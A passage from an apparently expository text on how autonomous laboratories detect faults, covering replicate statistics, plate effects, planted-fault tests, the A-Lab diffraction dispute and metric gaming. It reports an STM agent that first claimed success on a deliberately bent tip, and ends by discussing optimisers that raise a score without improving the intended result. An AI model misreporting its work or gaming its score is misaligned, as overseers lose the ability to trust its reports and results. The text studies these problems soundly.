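Staff at Ginkgo found the faulty reagent stocks because replicates gave different results. How far a laboratory can manage without such staff depends on how many faults show up this clearly. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) separates explicit failures, such as an error code or a lost connection, from implicit ones, such as drift and contamination. An explicit failure can stop the run, but the run continues through an implicit one, as when a chamber whose calibration has lapsed still reports its set conditions after the real conditions have shifted.

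### Faults that stop the run

A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor container can halt the A-Lab's robots at night. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack alert, and can log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making such repairs remotely. The operator watches through a camera on the robot's wrist and steers its arm with a 3D mouse. The researchers staged three faults: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Operators tended to finish faster when the mouse's knob controlled four of the arm's six movements and separate keys controlled the other two, but few people took part.

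Software can recover from some stoppages without human help. The platform in *La Agente Óptima* restarts a campaign after most unexpected faults, because dropped connections and sensor timeouts are usually temporary. It doesn't restart after a fault that would just happen again, such as one caused by an impossible recipe. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the platform waits for a person.

A failed run also leaves the optimiser without a result. If the software discards such runs, the optimiser may keep proposing similar conditions. *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth* (2022) instead gives each failed run the worst score so far, which moves the search away from conditions where the material doesn't form. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report that in only 35 growth runs this method produced strained films of SrRuO₃, a magnetic oxide, with the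 best electrical quality reported for such films.

They add that a result lost to faulty equipment needs more care because it is not evidence about the material. If a robot drops the most promising sample, giving it a worst-case score steers the search away from conditions that deserve another try. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which a laboratory blames the hardware for every unwanted result and throws away real evidence.

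### The best of a thousand readings

Random noise causes much of its harm when a laboratory selects the candidates with the best readings. Suppose a laboratory measures 1,000 candidates once each. Their true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so is the measurement noise. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed values is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best reading averages 3.24 × 1.41, about 4.6.

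True effects account for only half the variance of the readings, so on average half of the winning reading is luck. The winner's true effect averages about 2.3, while the largest true effect among the 1,000 candidates averages 3.24, so the laboratory has probably also missed its best candidate.

Measuring every candidate four times and averaging the results halves the noise but takes 4,000 measurements. The best average is then about 3.6 and its true effect about 2.9, because true effects account for 80% of the variance. A laboratory limited to 1,000 measurements would do better to measure 250 candidates four times each, which gives a winner with a true effect of about 2.5.

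An optimiser can make part of this correction in its surrogate model. With the right noise level, the model will predict about 2.3, not 4.6, for a repeat of the winning experiment. Wakabayashi and Otsuka explain that if the noise level is set too low, the model overfits small differences between readings. The optimiser may then keep choosing conditions that look promising only because of noise. They recommend using replicates to guide the setting, and an optimiser can run these itself if its rules allow it to repeat a condition.

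### Errors that replicates share

Averaging replicates reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each reading has independent noise with variance *σ*², and all of a candidate's replicates also share an error with variance *τ*². The average of *n* replicates then has an error variance of *τ*² + *σ*²/*n*, which stays above *τ*² however many replicates are added.

In the example of 1,000 candidates, suppose all the error comes from position on the plate, and each candidate occupies the same position on four plates. The best average is again 4.6 and its true effect is 2.3, as if the laboratory had measured each candidate once. But the result looks more trustworthy because the four readings agree.

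Such position effects are common. Wells at the edge of a plate tend to give different results because liquid evaporates from them faster, according to *Novel Bead-Based Epitope Assay is a sensitive and reliable tool*. *Three million images and morphological profiles of cells* reports that the problem occurs mainly in the outer two rows and columns and persists despite efforts to prevent it.

This kind of error can be measured in Tahoe-100M, a public screen of about 380 drugs on about 50 cancer cell lines. Each well held dozens of lines, which researchers often count as independent observations of a drug's effect. Huang (2026), in *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations*, tested that assumption by comparing pairs of wells that contained no drug. The lines' measurements shifted together from one well to the other, which would not happen if the lines were independent.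 The average shift of the other lines predicted each line's shift with a median correlation of 0.70. Wells at the same positions on other plates predicted it with a correlation of 0.47, so part of the error depended on the position and part was specific to the individual well.

About 35% of what two halves of a well had in common did not reappear when the same drug was tested in a second well at a different position. This estimate comes from nine drugs and has a 95% interval of 22% to 58%. The error was still large enough to produce false findings. A statistical test that treated the lines as independent found a significant difference between two untreated wells on 5 of 13 plates. The scores of two published prediction models fell by about a quarter to a third when Huang gave them data from a replicate well instead of the well they were predicting.

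Humidity in the room can also affect a whole series of runs. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) describes how Nega and colleagues searched the records of 8,470 robotic experiments on growing perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells, and found that the outcome depended on humidity. They then ran 1,296 targeted experiments to test whether traces of water were responsible. Without humidity readings, an optimiser cannot separate the effect of damp air from the effect of a bad recipe. Similarly, Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that assumes a fixed response will perform worse as its reagents age.

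Instrument drift gives neighbouring readings a similar error. In nanoindentation, a machine presses a tiny tip into a material and calculates hardness from the depth. *Accelerated Materials Discovery through Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization of Real-World Indentation Workflows* (2025) treats vertical drift as a bias rather than noise, because it shifts the measured depth and therefore the hardness. The usual remedy is to wait 80 seconds for the drift to settle. Adjusting the wait to the measured drift kept the paper's model accurate and cut the total time by up to about half when drift was mild.

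A loop can tolerate some errors of scale. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) used published data to simulate searches for microfluidic designs, with every reading 20% too high or too low. The best method that kept measuring and updating needed about 3.2 measurements to reach its target. A model that started with perfect information but never updated needed between 5.8 and 7.3. However, the simulation put the target on the same faulty scale, as if the laboratory had measured it with the same instrument. A laboratory that took its target from a handbook would be aiming at the wrong value.

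### What the automatic defences catch

| Defence | What it can expose or reduce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates | Random scatter, or one bad dispense | An error that all the replicates share |
| Controls | A dead reagent or a failed plate | A fault that affects only the other wells |
| Randomised layout | Position effects, which it turns into scatter | An error that affects the whole plate |
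| Repeated standards | Drift between one standard and the next | An error that affects samples but not the standard |
| Drift model | Gradual change in the instrument | A real change in the material that follows the same course |
| Orthogonal measurement | A fault in one instrument | A sample that was already spoiled |
| Rerun in another laboratory | Local air, water, reagents and calibration | A mistake in the protocol or analysis that both laboratories use |

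Randomising the layout is easy and effective, but the laboratory has to do it before the experiment. If each of a candidate's four replicates goes to an unrelated position, the position errors partly cancel and the winner's figures return to 3.6 and 2.9. *Transformation, normalization and batch effect in the analysis of mass spectrometry data* (2016) describes a comparison of patients and healthy people in which group and plate coincided completely in 25 of 34 batches. Those batches were useless for comparing the groups because no later statistics could separate the effect of the disease from that of the plate.

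Convenience often limits randomisation. The developers of the bead assay first placed triplicates at random on two plates and found no consistent position effect. They put later triplicates in adjacent wells, which was faster but made any local error harder to notice. *RxRx1* (2023), a collection of cell images from the drug-discovery company Recursion, randomised the positions of its 1,108 treatments, but for operational reasons it divided them into four groups and always kept the treatments in each group on the same plate.

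Recursion also used 31 of the 308 usable wells on each plate for controls. It found that some wells had not received their intended reagent and relabelled them as empty, which kept dispensing errors from being mistaken for treatments with no effect.

Controls can go wrong too. *Dose-response modeling in high-throughput cancer drug screenings* (2018) describes wells that should have shown the background signal but had picked up material from neighbouring positive controls. A simple average put the background at 14.5% of the positive signal, compared with 3.5% using a method that allowed for the contamination. Software that subtracted that average would have distorted every drug's result on the affected plates.

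Measuring a standard at regular intervals shows when an instrument has drifted, and a drift model estimates the change between those checks. One approach adds time to the optimiser's surrogate model, so older readings count for less. In *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems*, Mishra, Seaberg and colleagues (2025) used this approach to keep an X-ray beam aligned through six crystals with twelve adjustable settings, but only in simulation. Wakabayashi and Otsuka found few systematic demonstrations of this in closed-loop materials laboratories.

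Orthogonal measurements, which use different kinds of instrument, are less independent if both instruments examine the same sample. Xu and colleagues point out that a second measurement of the same sample repeats any error made in preparing it, and that different kinds of instrument may not have independent errors. Repeating the experiment in another laboratory changes much more. Olsen's team got very different yields when it remade some published protein recipes. Such a result shows that something differs between the laboratories, but it doesn't identify the cause because so much changes at once.

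All of these defences use up wells, samples or machine time. In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues argue that every closed-loop laboratory needs routine testing as well as controls specific to each study, and that low-cost equipment needs especially rigorous reproducibility checks.

### Planted faults

A laboratory can learn how well its checks work by planting faults and counting how many they catch. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AEGIS* with the Opentrons OT-2, a widely used pipetting robot. Robots costing $100,000 to $300,000 monitor the pressure inside the pipette, but the OT-2 has no sensor that detects whether liquid has entered or left the tip. The researchers added a camera that recorded the tip at four points in each transfer. They then used a statistical model of normal transfers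 to flag unusual ones.

The model flagged 23 of 36 planted faults, but it also flagged 6 of 10 normal transfers. It caught five of the six cases where the robot dispensed nothing, but only one of six air bubbles. Partial dispenses were easier to spot when more liquid stayed in the tip. The model caught all three when the tip released a quarter of its liquid, but only one of three when it released three-quarters.

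In live use, a language model that can read images had to confirm each flag before the software paused the robot. With coloured dyes, this combination caught three of five partial dispenses for each colour. When the language model examined every transfer, it caught all five. With water, the combination caught none of five and the language model examining every transfer caught one, because a clear liquid in a clear tip was barely visible on camera.

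Errors in the written instructions were much easier to catch. Setty and colleagues gave five language models a list of 22 rules, such as using a fresh tip before filling a control well. Every model found all 13 planted errors and raised one to three false alarms. The models also found a real mistake, a reused pipette tip, in two of the manufacturer's tutorials.

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents that analyse data. In *DISCERN*, they planted defects such as contaminating RNA in real biological datasets and included clean datasets for comparison. Across eight models, agents earned a perfect score in 60.8% of these data checks. Some lost points for rejecting sound data, an error that would also mislead an optimiser.

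Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, planted a fault in a working instrument. A scanning tunnelling microscope maps a surface by moving a very sharp metal tip across it. The tip has to be conditioned, or reshaped with voltage pulses or gentle contact, until the image shows individual atoms. Language-model agents had already done this successfully, and a human expert had confirmed the results.

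The researchers then bent a tip on purpose and did not tell the agent. The agent first reported success, but the operator rejected the result. Later it noticed bursts of current over a smooth area and suggested that the tip had a second point. After trying every procedure available to it, the agent stopped instead of delivering bad images, though it never realised that the tip was bent. An expert who knew about the bend could not restore a full image either, and Cheng and colleagues caution that the agent's observations may not have been enough to identify the cause.

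### Duhem: theory or apparatus?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To predict a reading, a scientist also needs assumptions about the sample, the apparatus and the theory used to interpret the reading. If the predicted reading doesn't appear, logic shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on good sense to decide which.

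In Tahoe-100M, for example, most of the wells on the thirteenth plate did not resemble wells elsewhere that supposedly received the same drug at the same dose. The cause could be the records, the dosing or the handling, and Huang concludes that the public data are not enough to determine which.

Adding more instruments doesn't always reveal which one is wrong. *Exposure-averaged Gaussian Processes for Combining Overlapping Datasets* (2026) simulated four astronomical instruments observing the same star at the same times. The method could separate the instruments' drift from the star's signal, but it could not determine with certainty which instrument was drifting in which direction. Comparing instruments reveals only the differences between them, although having more of them makes the odd one out easier to identify.

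Scientists often find the faulty part by changing one thing at a time. After the bent-tip test, Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight tip and started a new run. The agent worked for 222 minutes without finding a clean area, then gave up and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a new part of the surface. The agent then succeeded in 29 minutes with only one mild adjustment to the tip, so the main problem had probably been the surface. The agent could not have run this test because the holder turns only by hand. An automated laboratory can distinguish errors in the theory from faults in the apparatus only where its machines can change one and keep the other fixed.

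The assumptions also include the software used to interpret a reading. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested this in a simulated laboratory. Agents heated an unknown material and used a supplied heat-flow model to work out its properties. In some tasks, the model left out a real physical effect, such as that of a glued joint inside the sample. In one example, the model fitted the data almost perfectly but gave a conductivity 12% too low.

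The agents had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained each true value. When physics was missing, the ranges from seven of the nine models contained the true value in only 20% to 62% of cases. The figure was 94% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra named the missing physics in 66% of its attempts. In the rest, its ranges still contained the true value in 82% of cases, partly because it chose experiments, such as gentle heating, in which the missing physics hardly mattered. This partly answers Duhem, because an experimenter who cannot tell which assumption is false can sometimes choose a test that depends less on the doubtful ones.

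### Collins: how to recognise a good instrument

Changing the apparatus helps only if someone can tell which apparatus works. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that this judgement can become circular when the result is in dispute, a problem he called the experimenter's regress. He had studied the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect before they could judge the detectors, but they needed a good detector to find that out.

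The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration breaks the circle. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into the detectors, and their method of analysis found these pulses better than Weber's. Researchers can thus check an instrument on cases with known answers before relying on it for disputed ones. Closed-loop laboratories do this routinely, as Ginkgo did with the protein standards on its plates.

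Scientists who calibrate an instrument assume that the unknown sample affects it in the same way as the standard. Weber argued that real gravitational waves might differ in form from the test pulses, so his method could still be better at finding them. His critics answered by applying his method to their own data. They found nothing that way either, so their case did not rest on calibration alone.

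An optimiser makes this weakness more important because it looks for extreme results. The reading it ranks highest is the most likely to be partly due to luck, and it may also lie outside the range of the standards. If the only problem is that the reading is too large, the laboratory can often dilute the sample by a known factor and measure it within the calibrated range. A result of a new kind is harder to check. No standard crystal had the five-fold symmetry that Shechtman saw, so a microscope that gave correct patterns for every known crystal could still have given a wrong pattern for the new one. Checking such a result takes measurements that rest on different assumptions, and someone has to judge whether the assumptions are different enough.

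## When the data are misread: the A-Lab dispute

A laboratory with working instruments can still draw doubtful conclusions from its data. The best-documented example is the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley. Critics accepted the lab's X-ray measurements and used them as evidence, but disputed which materials had produced them.

### How a diffraction pattern identifies a material

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. X-rays that bounce off successive layers of atoms reinforce one another only at certain angles, given by Bragg's law, *λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*, where *λ* is the wavelength and *d* is the distance between layers. The instrument records a peak at the angle 2*θ*. The usual copper source emits X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), so layers 4.203 Å apart produce a peak at 21.1°. The grains of a powder point in every direction,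 so one sweep of the detector can pick up all the peaks.

The positions of the peaks give the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. But the pattern does not directly identify the elements, so two compounds with the same arrangement of atoms and similar dimensions can produce almost the same pattern. Many powders also contain several crystalline materials, called phases, whose patterns add together and overlap.

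Software usually identifies phases in two steps. It first searches a library for phases whose main peaks match the measured ones, a method that dates from 1938. It then performs a Rietveld refinement, which calculates the whole pattern expected from the chosen phases and adjusts their dimensions, proportions and peak shapes to fit the data. A common measure of the remaining misfit is *R*_wp = √(Σ*w*(*y*_obs − *y*_calc)² / Σ*w**y*_obs²), where *y*_obs and *y*_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle and *w* gives more weight to the more precise measurements. Refinement adjusts only the phases it starts with, so if the true phase is missing, the software still fits the wrong phases to the data as closely as it can.

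The A-Lab dispute is largely about whether crystals were ordered, with each metal in its own positions, or disordered, with two metals sharing positions at random. For example, potassium can randomly replace sodium in table salt, in any proportion, to form a solid solution. The Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, contains only ordered structures, because standard calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. A compound that chemists have long known in disordered form can therefore appear in the database as an ordered crystal that nobody has made.

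### How the A-Lab worked

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, started with compounds that the Materials Project marked as theoretical and predicted to be stable or nearly so. A program removed any whose composition appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, and 146 of them were expected to be stable in air. The team chose 58 that it could make from readily available powders.

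For each target, one model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and another proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute diffraction scan from 10° to 100°.

A neural network then identified the phases. It had been trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements, so it could in principle choose a known compound instead of the target. The software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most common answer. The software used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. But all 100 runs relied on the same training, so they could share a mistake.

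A second program refined the phases the network had picked. According to the supplementary information from Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, this program was trained on eight patterns, all from samples of a single lithium manganese oxide, with a reward for lowering *R*_wp in few steps. The team then tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds. These mixtures were much simpler than many of the A-Lab's own products.

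The A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software estimated that the target made up more than half of the powder. Otherwise, the laboratory used the phases it had identified to choose another recipe. This approach worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. The first four recipes gave glassy products at 1,100°C. At 800°C, all four produced the same two intermediate compounds, and calculations showed that these would release only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom in forming the target. The A-Lab then tried two other combinations of starting powders. One produced a different intermediate, which would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and at 1,000°C this recipe gave a powder that was 75% target.

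The A-Lab tested 355 recipes in 17 days and, by its own count, made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 35 of the 41, so only six depended on what the laboratory had learned from its failures. In its paper, the team described the compounds as novel and said it knew of no earlier synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on the social network X within days of publication and wrote to *Nature*, as VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then suggested they work together on a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). They published it with colleagues in March 2024.

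Leeman and colleagues examined the 41 compounds that the A-Lab had reported and two more that its team had made with manual help. In seven of these 43, the target made up less than half of the powder. They classified the problems with the other 36, which the A-Lab's team considered full successes.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit between model and data | 18 | The model for KMn₃O₆ misses some of the main peaks |
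| Fitted structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | The file for Mg₃NiO₄ describes a disordered crystal, but the prediction was ordered |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering | 24 | Ordered and disordered Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have almost identical patterns |
| Compound already reported | 3 | Other chemists described MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ in 1993 |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because many compounds had several problems. CaFe₂P₂O₉ was the only compound in which the critics found none, and it was also the A-Lab's best example of learning from failed recipes.

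The evidence for ordering was missing for a different reason in each compound. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering would raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the strongest peak's height. The A-Lab's model greatly overestimated this peak, which is evidence against ordering. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a wider scan would have helped little, because the ordered and disordered patterns hardly differ. The disordered form is a variety of Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

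Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three of the 58 predicted compounds it targeted (5%), one of them with manual help. Other researchers had already reported all three, so the critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

### The case of Mg₃NiO₄

The A-Lab heated magnesium oxide and nickel oxide to 1,000°C but did not obtain Mg₃NiO₄. Its team reground the product by hand, reheated it and reported a pure phase. The Materials Project had predicted an ordered crystal, with nickel at the corners of a cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. The main alternative explanation for the product was a disordered solid solution, in which the two metals share all these positions at random.

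The size of the cube is one clue. By Vegard's law, the lattice parameter of a solid solution (here, the length of the cube's edge) varies linearly with composition between the values for the pure compounds. The edge is 4.214 Å for magnesium oxide and 4.1718 Å for nickel oxide, so a 3:1 mixture should have an edge of ¾ × 4.214 + ¼ × 4.1718, or about 4.2035 Å. The A-Lab's structure file gives 4.2031 Å. Working backward from this value gives a nickel content of about 26%, close to the 25% in the recipe.

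This agreement suggests that the two oxides had combined in the intended proportions, since unreacted oxides would have produced two sets of peaks. But the lattice parameter does not show whether the metals were ordered, because an ordered crystal with the same composition could have almost the same dimensions.

The A-Lab's pattern has no peak at 21.1°, which is evidence that the crystal is disordered. In the disordered crystal, all the metal positions scatter X-rays equally on average, so the waves from the corners and faces of the unit cell cancel at this angle. In the ordered crystal they cancel only partly, leaving a wave proportional to *f*_Ni − *f*_Mg, the difference in scattering between nickel and magnesium. Scattering depends mainly on the number of electrons, 28 for nickel and 12 for magnesium, so an ordered crystal should produce an easily visible peak.

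Leeman and colleagues therefore identify the powder as a member of a well-studied series of magnesium–nickel oxides. The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues now lists a 1992 paper on the same series but gives no entry code for it from the main database of inorganic crystals. A search limited to that database could easily have missed the paper. The critics add that a different recipe might still produce the ordered compound.

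### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. He presented further data to support the syntheses and wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", as Chemistry World reported. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, not what the best human could do with its samples. That aim is reasonable for a test of automation, but the paper also claimed new materials, and that claim depended on the refinements.

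*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, Dairaghi reports in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because diffraction alone could not distinguish the target from other known phases. The team also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the A-Lab's training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis before *Nature* published it. The reported success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

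The correction also says that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original statement that 52 of the 58 targets had no known synthesis reports. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a related material for all but 13 of the 57 remaining targets. The article's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel", but the short summary below the abstract still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

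The critique and the correction both use the number 36, but they count different things.

| | The 36 in the critique | The 36 in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| What the number means | Compounds that the team had classed as full successes | Compounds that the team confirmed by re-analysis |
| Two compounds made with manual help, including Mg₃NiO₄ | Included | Excluded |
| Seven compounds that made up less than half of the powder | Excluded | Included if confirmed |
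| Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ | Included | Removed |
| Known disordered version of a target | Counted as a problem | Counted as a success |

It would therefore be wrong to say that the correction cleared the same 36 compounds that the critics had questioned.

### What remains disputed

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as making the target. The corrected article accepts either an ordered or a partly disordered version. It checked whether known phases other than the target could explain each pattern, so a known disordered version of the target did not count as a rival explanation. Leeman and colleagues, for example, fitted the pattern for Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ with tin oxide and a disordered compound first reported in 1986. The corrected supplement cites the same compound as a related material reported earlier. The two sides could therefore agree about what that sample contained and still disagree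 about whether the A-Lab had succeeded.

Szymanski and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that the calculations cannot represent disorder. Leeman and colleagues reject it because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The choice of definition also affects whether the experiments confirm the predictions. The Materials Project had calculated that particular ordered crystals would be stable or nearly so, and a disordered product does not confirm that. The corrected article still presents the A-Lab's success rate as evidence that such calculations can identify compounds that chemists can make.

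The re-analysis probably deserves more weight than the critics' fits on whether the targets were present at all, because the A-Lab's team had the original measurements, while the critics had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. The team says that, for each of the 36 targets, it could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But it was reviewing its own work, and it acknowledges that many samples contain prominent by-products.

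The claim of discovery is weaker. The corrected supplement lists no earlier report for four of the 40 re-analysed compounds: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. These are the clearest remaining candidates for new materials, but Leeman and colleagues had objected to all four. The diffraction pattern expected from CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate without calcium, and they considered the original fits for the other three too poor to show anything. New fits may answer the second objection, but answering the first requires measuring the sample's composition.

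### Who caught the mistake

Outside chemists caught the misreading after publication, the last point at which anyone could review the claim. They could check the analysis only because the A-Lab's team had published its plots and structure files. Even so, the correction came 26 months after the article.

People at the A-Lab had come close to noticing the problem much earlier. When the automatic refinement fitted badly, they analysed the pattern by hand, and if they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target. A better fit should have prompted them to ask whether that disordered compound was already known. Instead, they counted the result as a success if the structure and overall composition matched the target. Human analysis did not prevent the error because the rule for success did not require anyone to check for a known disordered compound.

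An earlier case from organic chemistry also shows that people can misidentify a robot's products. In 2018, Granda and colleagues described a robot that used machine learning to search for new reactions. Its software detected only whether a mixture had reacted, and chemists worked out the structures of the products. In 2019, the group corrected the identity of one compound.

### Whether software could have caught it

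Software could have found several of the A-Lab's problems. Leeman and colleagues used a standard program to find the symmetry of each published structure and compared it with the symmetry claimed in the paper. This check revealed the mismatch for Mg₃NiO₄, and a laboratory could run it on every result. A program can also flag a strong peak that the model doesn't account for, or search current databases for a compound before anyone calls it new.

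Disorder is harder because the software has to include a disordered structure among its candidates. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until AI systems can handle metals that share positions, "a knowledgeable human is needed to analyse the data".

The Berkeley group has since built a tool that tests rival explanations more thoroughly. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, describe software that searches combinations of up to five phases, starting with single phases and adding one at a time. A quick comparison of peaks removes unlikely candidates, and a Rietveld refinement tests the rest. The search continues along a branch only if the extra phase improves the fit by at least a set amount, 2% by default. Dara then reports all the combinations that fit well instead of just the best one. If a chemist hopes to have made a solid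 solution, for example, the software can compare that explanation with a simple mixture of the starting compounds.

Dara groups phases with nearly identical patterns and represents each group by the phase with the highest figure of merit, 1/((1 − *ρ*) + Δ*U*). Here 1 − *ρ* measures the misfit, and Δ*U* is the sum of the percentage changes that the refinement makes to the three edges of the repeating unit. For the Mg₃NiO₄ powder, Δ*U* would be about 0.8 for magnesium oxide, 1.0 for the known compound MgNiO₂ and 2.3 for nickel oxide. If all three fitted equally well and fell into one group, Dara would select magnesium oxide as the representative, even though a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. This could mislead a reader who looked only at the representative, but Dara would also list the other two phases, which would show the ambiguity.

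The tool is not designed to determine which atoms occupy which positions, so it would not settle most of the disputes about ordering. It leaves ambiguous cases to an expert or a further measurement. Fei and colleagues think reliable identification is especially important in closed-loop laboratories, where algorithms choose the next experiment and may handle a wrong interpretation less well than a human expert would.

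High accuracy figures for diffraction software can be misleading. Fei and colleagues cite a neural network that identified the phases in complex mixtures almost perfectly and estimated their proportions with 86% accuracy, but its training mixtures came from only 170 compounds made of the same four elements. Another network identified single phases with 98.5% accuracy when given the elements present, and scored 80% on experimental scans. Neither network's figures measure how well it distinguishes ordered from disordered crystals. The A-Lab team's re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 successes its software reported, or 90%, counting disordered versions as correct. That percentage leaves out any targets the software failed to recognise.

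When two structures give the same pattern, even better software needs other information to choose between them. Measuring the elements present can help, but an average over the whole powder would be the same for Mg₃NiO₄ and for an unreacted 3:1 mixture of the two oxides. An electron microscope that maps the elements grain by grain could distinguish the two. The A-Lab's team used this method to explain one of the lab's failures, an attempt to make a calcium chromium phosphate. The ratio of phosphorus to metal in the product was 0.37 instead of the expected 0.66, which suggested that some of the phosphate had evaporated.

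Even a perfect map of the elements would not show whether two metals alternate regularly within a grain. Neutron diffraction can sometimes show this, because metals that scatter X-rays almost identically may scatter neutrons differently. Leeman and colleagues cite a study that used it to detect partial ordering of nickel and cobalt in a phosphate. Neutron diffraction needs a reactor or a large accelerator, so a laboratory like the A-Lab would have to send its samples away and leave the claim open until the results came back.

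## When the AI improves the score and not the result

The A-Lab's team chose to stop work on a target once it seemed to make up more than half of the powder, and no X-ray measurement could show whether that was a good threshold. In every closed-loop laboratory, the experiment determines the readouts, but people decide what to measure and how to turn the readouts into a score. An optimiser can then raise the score without improving what it was meant to measure, which is called metric gaming. Physical experiments do not prevent this, because a gamed score can be calculated entirely from genuine readings.

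Bisht and colleagues argue that people choose the property to pursue. People also choose the measurement conditions, and the protein mixtures ranked differently in Ginkgo's plates than in the tubes that gave the headline cost. Someone must also write the scoring formula, and an early physical example of metric gaming began with that formula.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. A program connected ten transistors through programmable switches, measured what each circuit did, and bred new designs from those that scored best. The circuit was meant to oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing.

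The score for any frequency above 60 Hz was

*a* + *k* × (*f*_min / *f*_max) × (*f*_target − |*f*_target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over 20 samples and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last bracket is largest at 25 kHz. A strong output earned points even if it was only noise. Layzell had found this necessary because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on.

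Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, rather than generating their own signal. The waves stayed stable for the two milliseconds of the measurement, which was long enough for a good score.

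The radios produced 10 to 50 millivolts, below the minimum of 100 millivolts that the researchers required to count a circuit as a success. The score did not include that requirement.

The score didn't require a circuit to work anywhere other than where it was tested, and even successful circuits could depend on their surroundings. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, the oscilloscope measuring the circuits had become part of their wiring, and they failed without it. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

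Bird and Layzell were interested in how new senses evolve, and they were pleased with the radio because the circuit had evolved a sensor that nobody had designed. Whether such a result is a failure or a discovery depends on what people wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems and argues that the same search process produces both breakthroughs and exploits. When the program AlphaGo played its most famous move against Lee Sedol in 2016, some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. A laboratory that threw out every strange high score would lose some of its best results.

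### Gaming with and without intent

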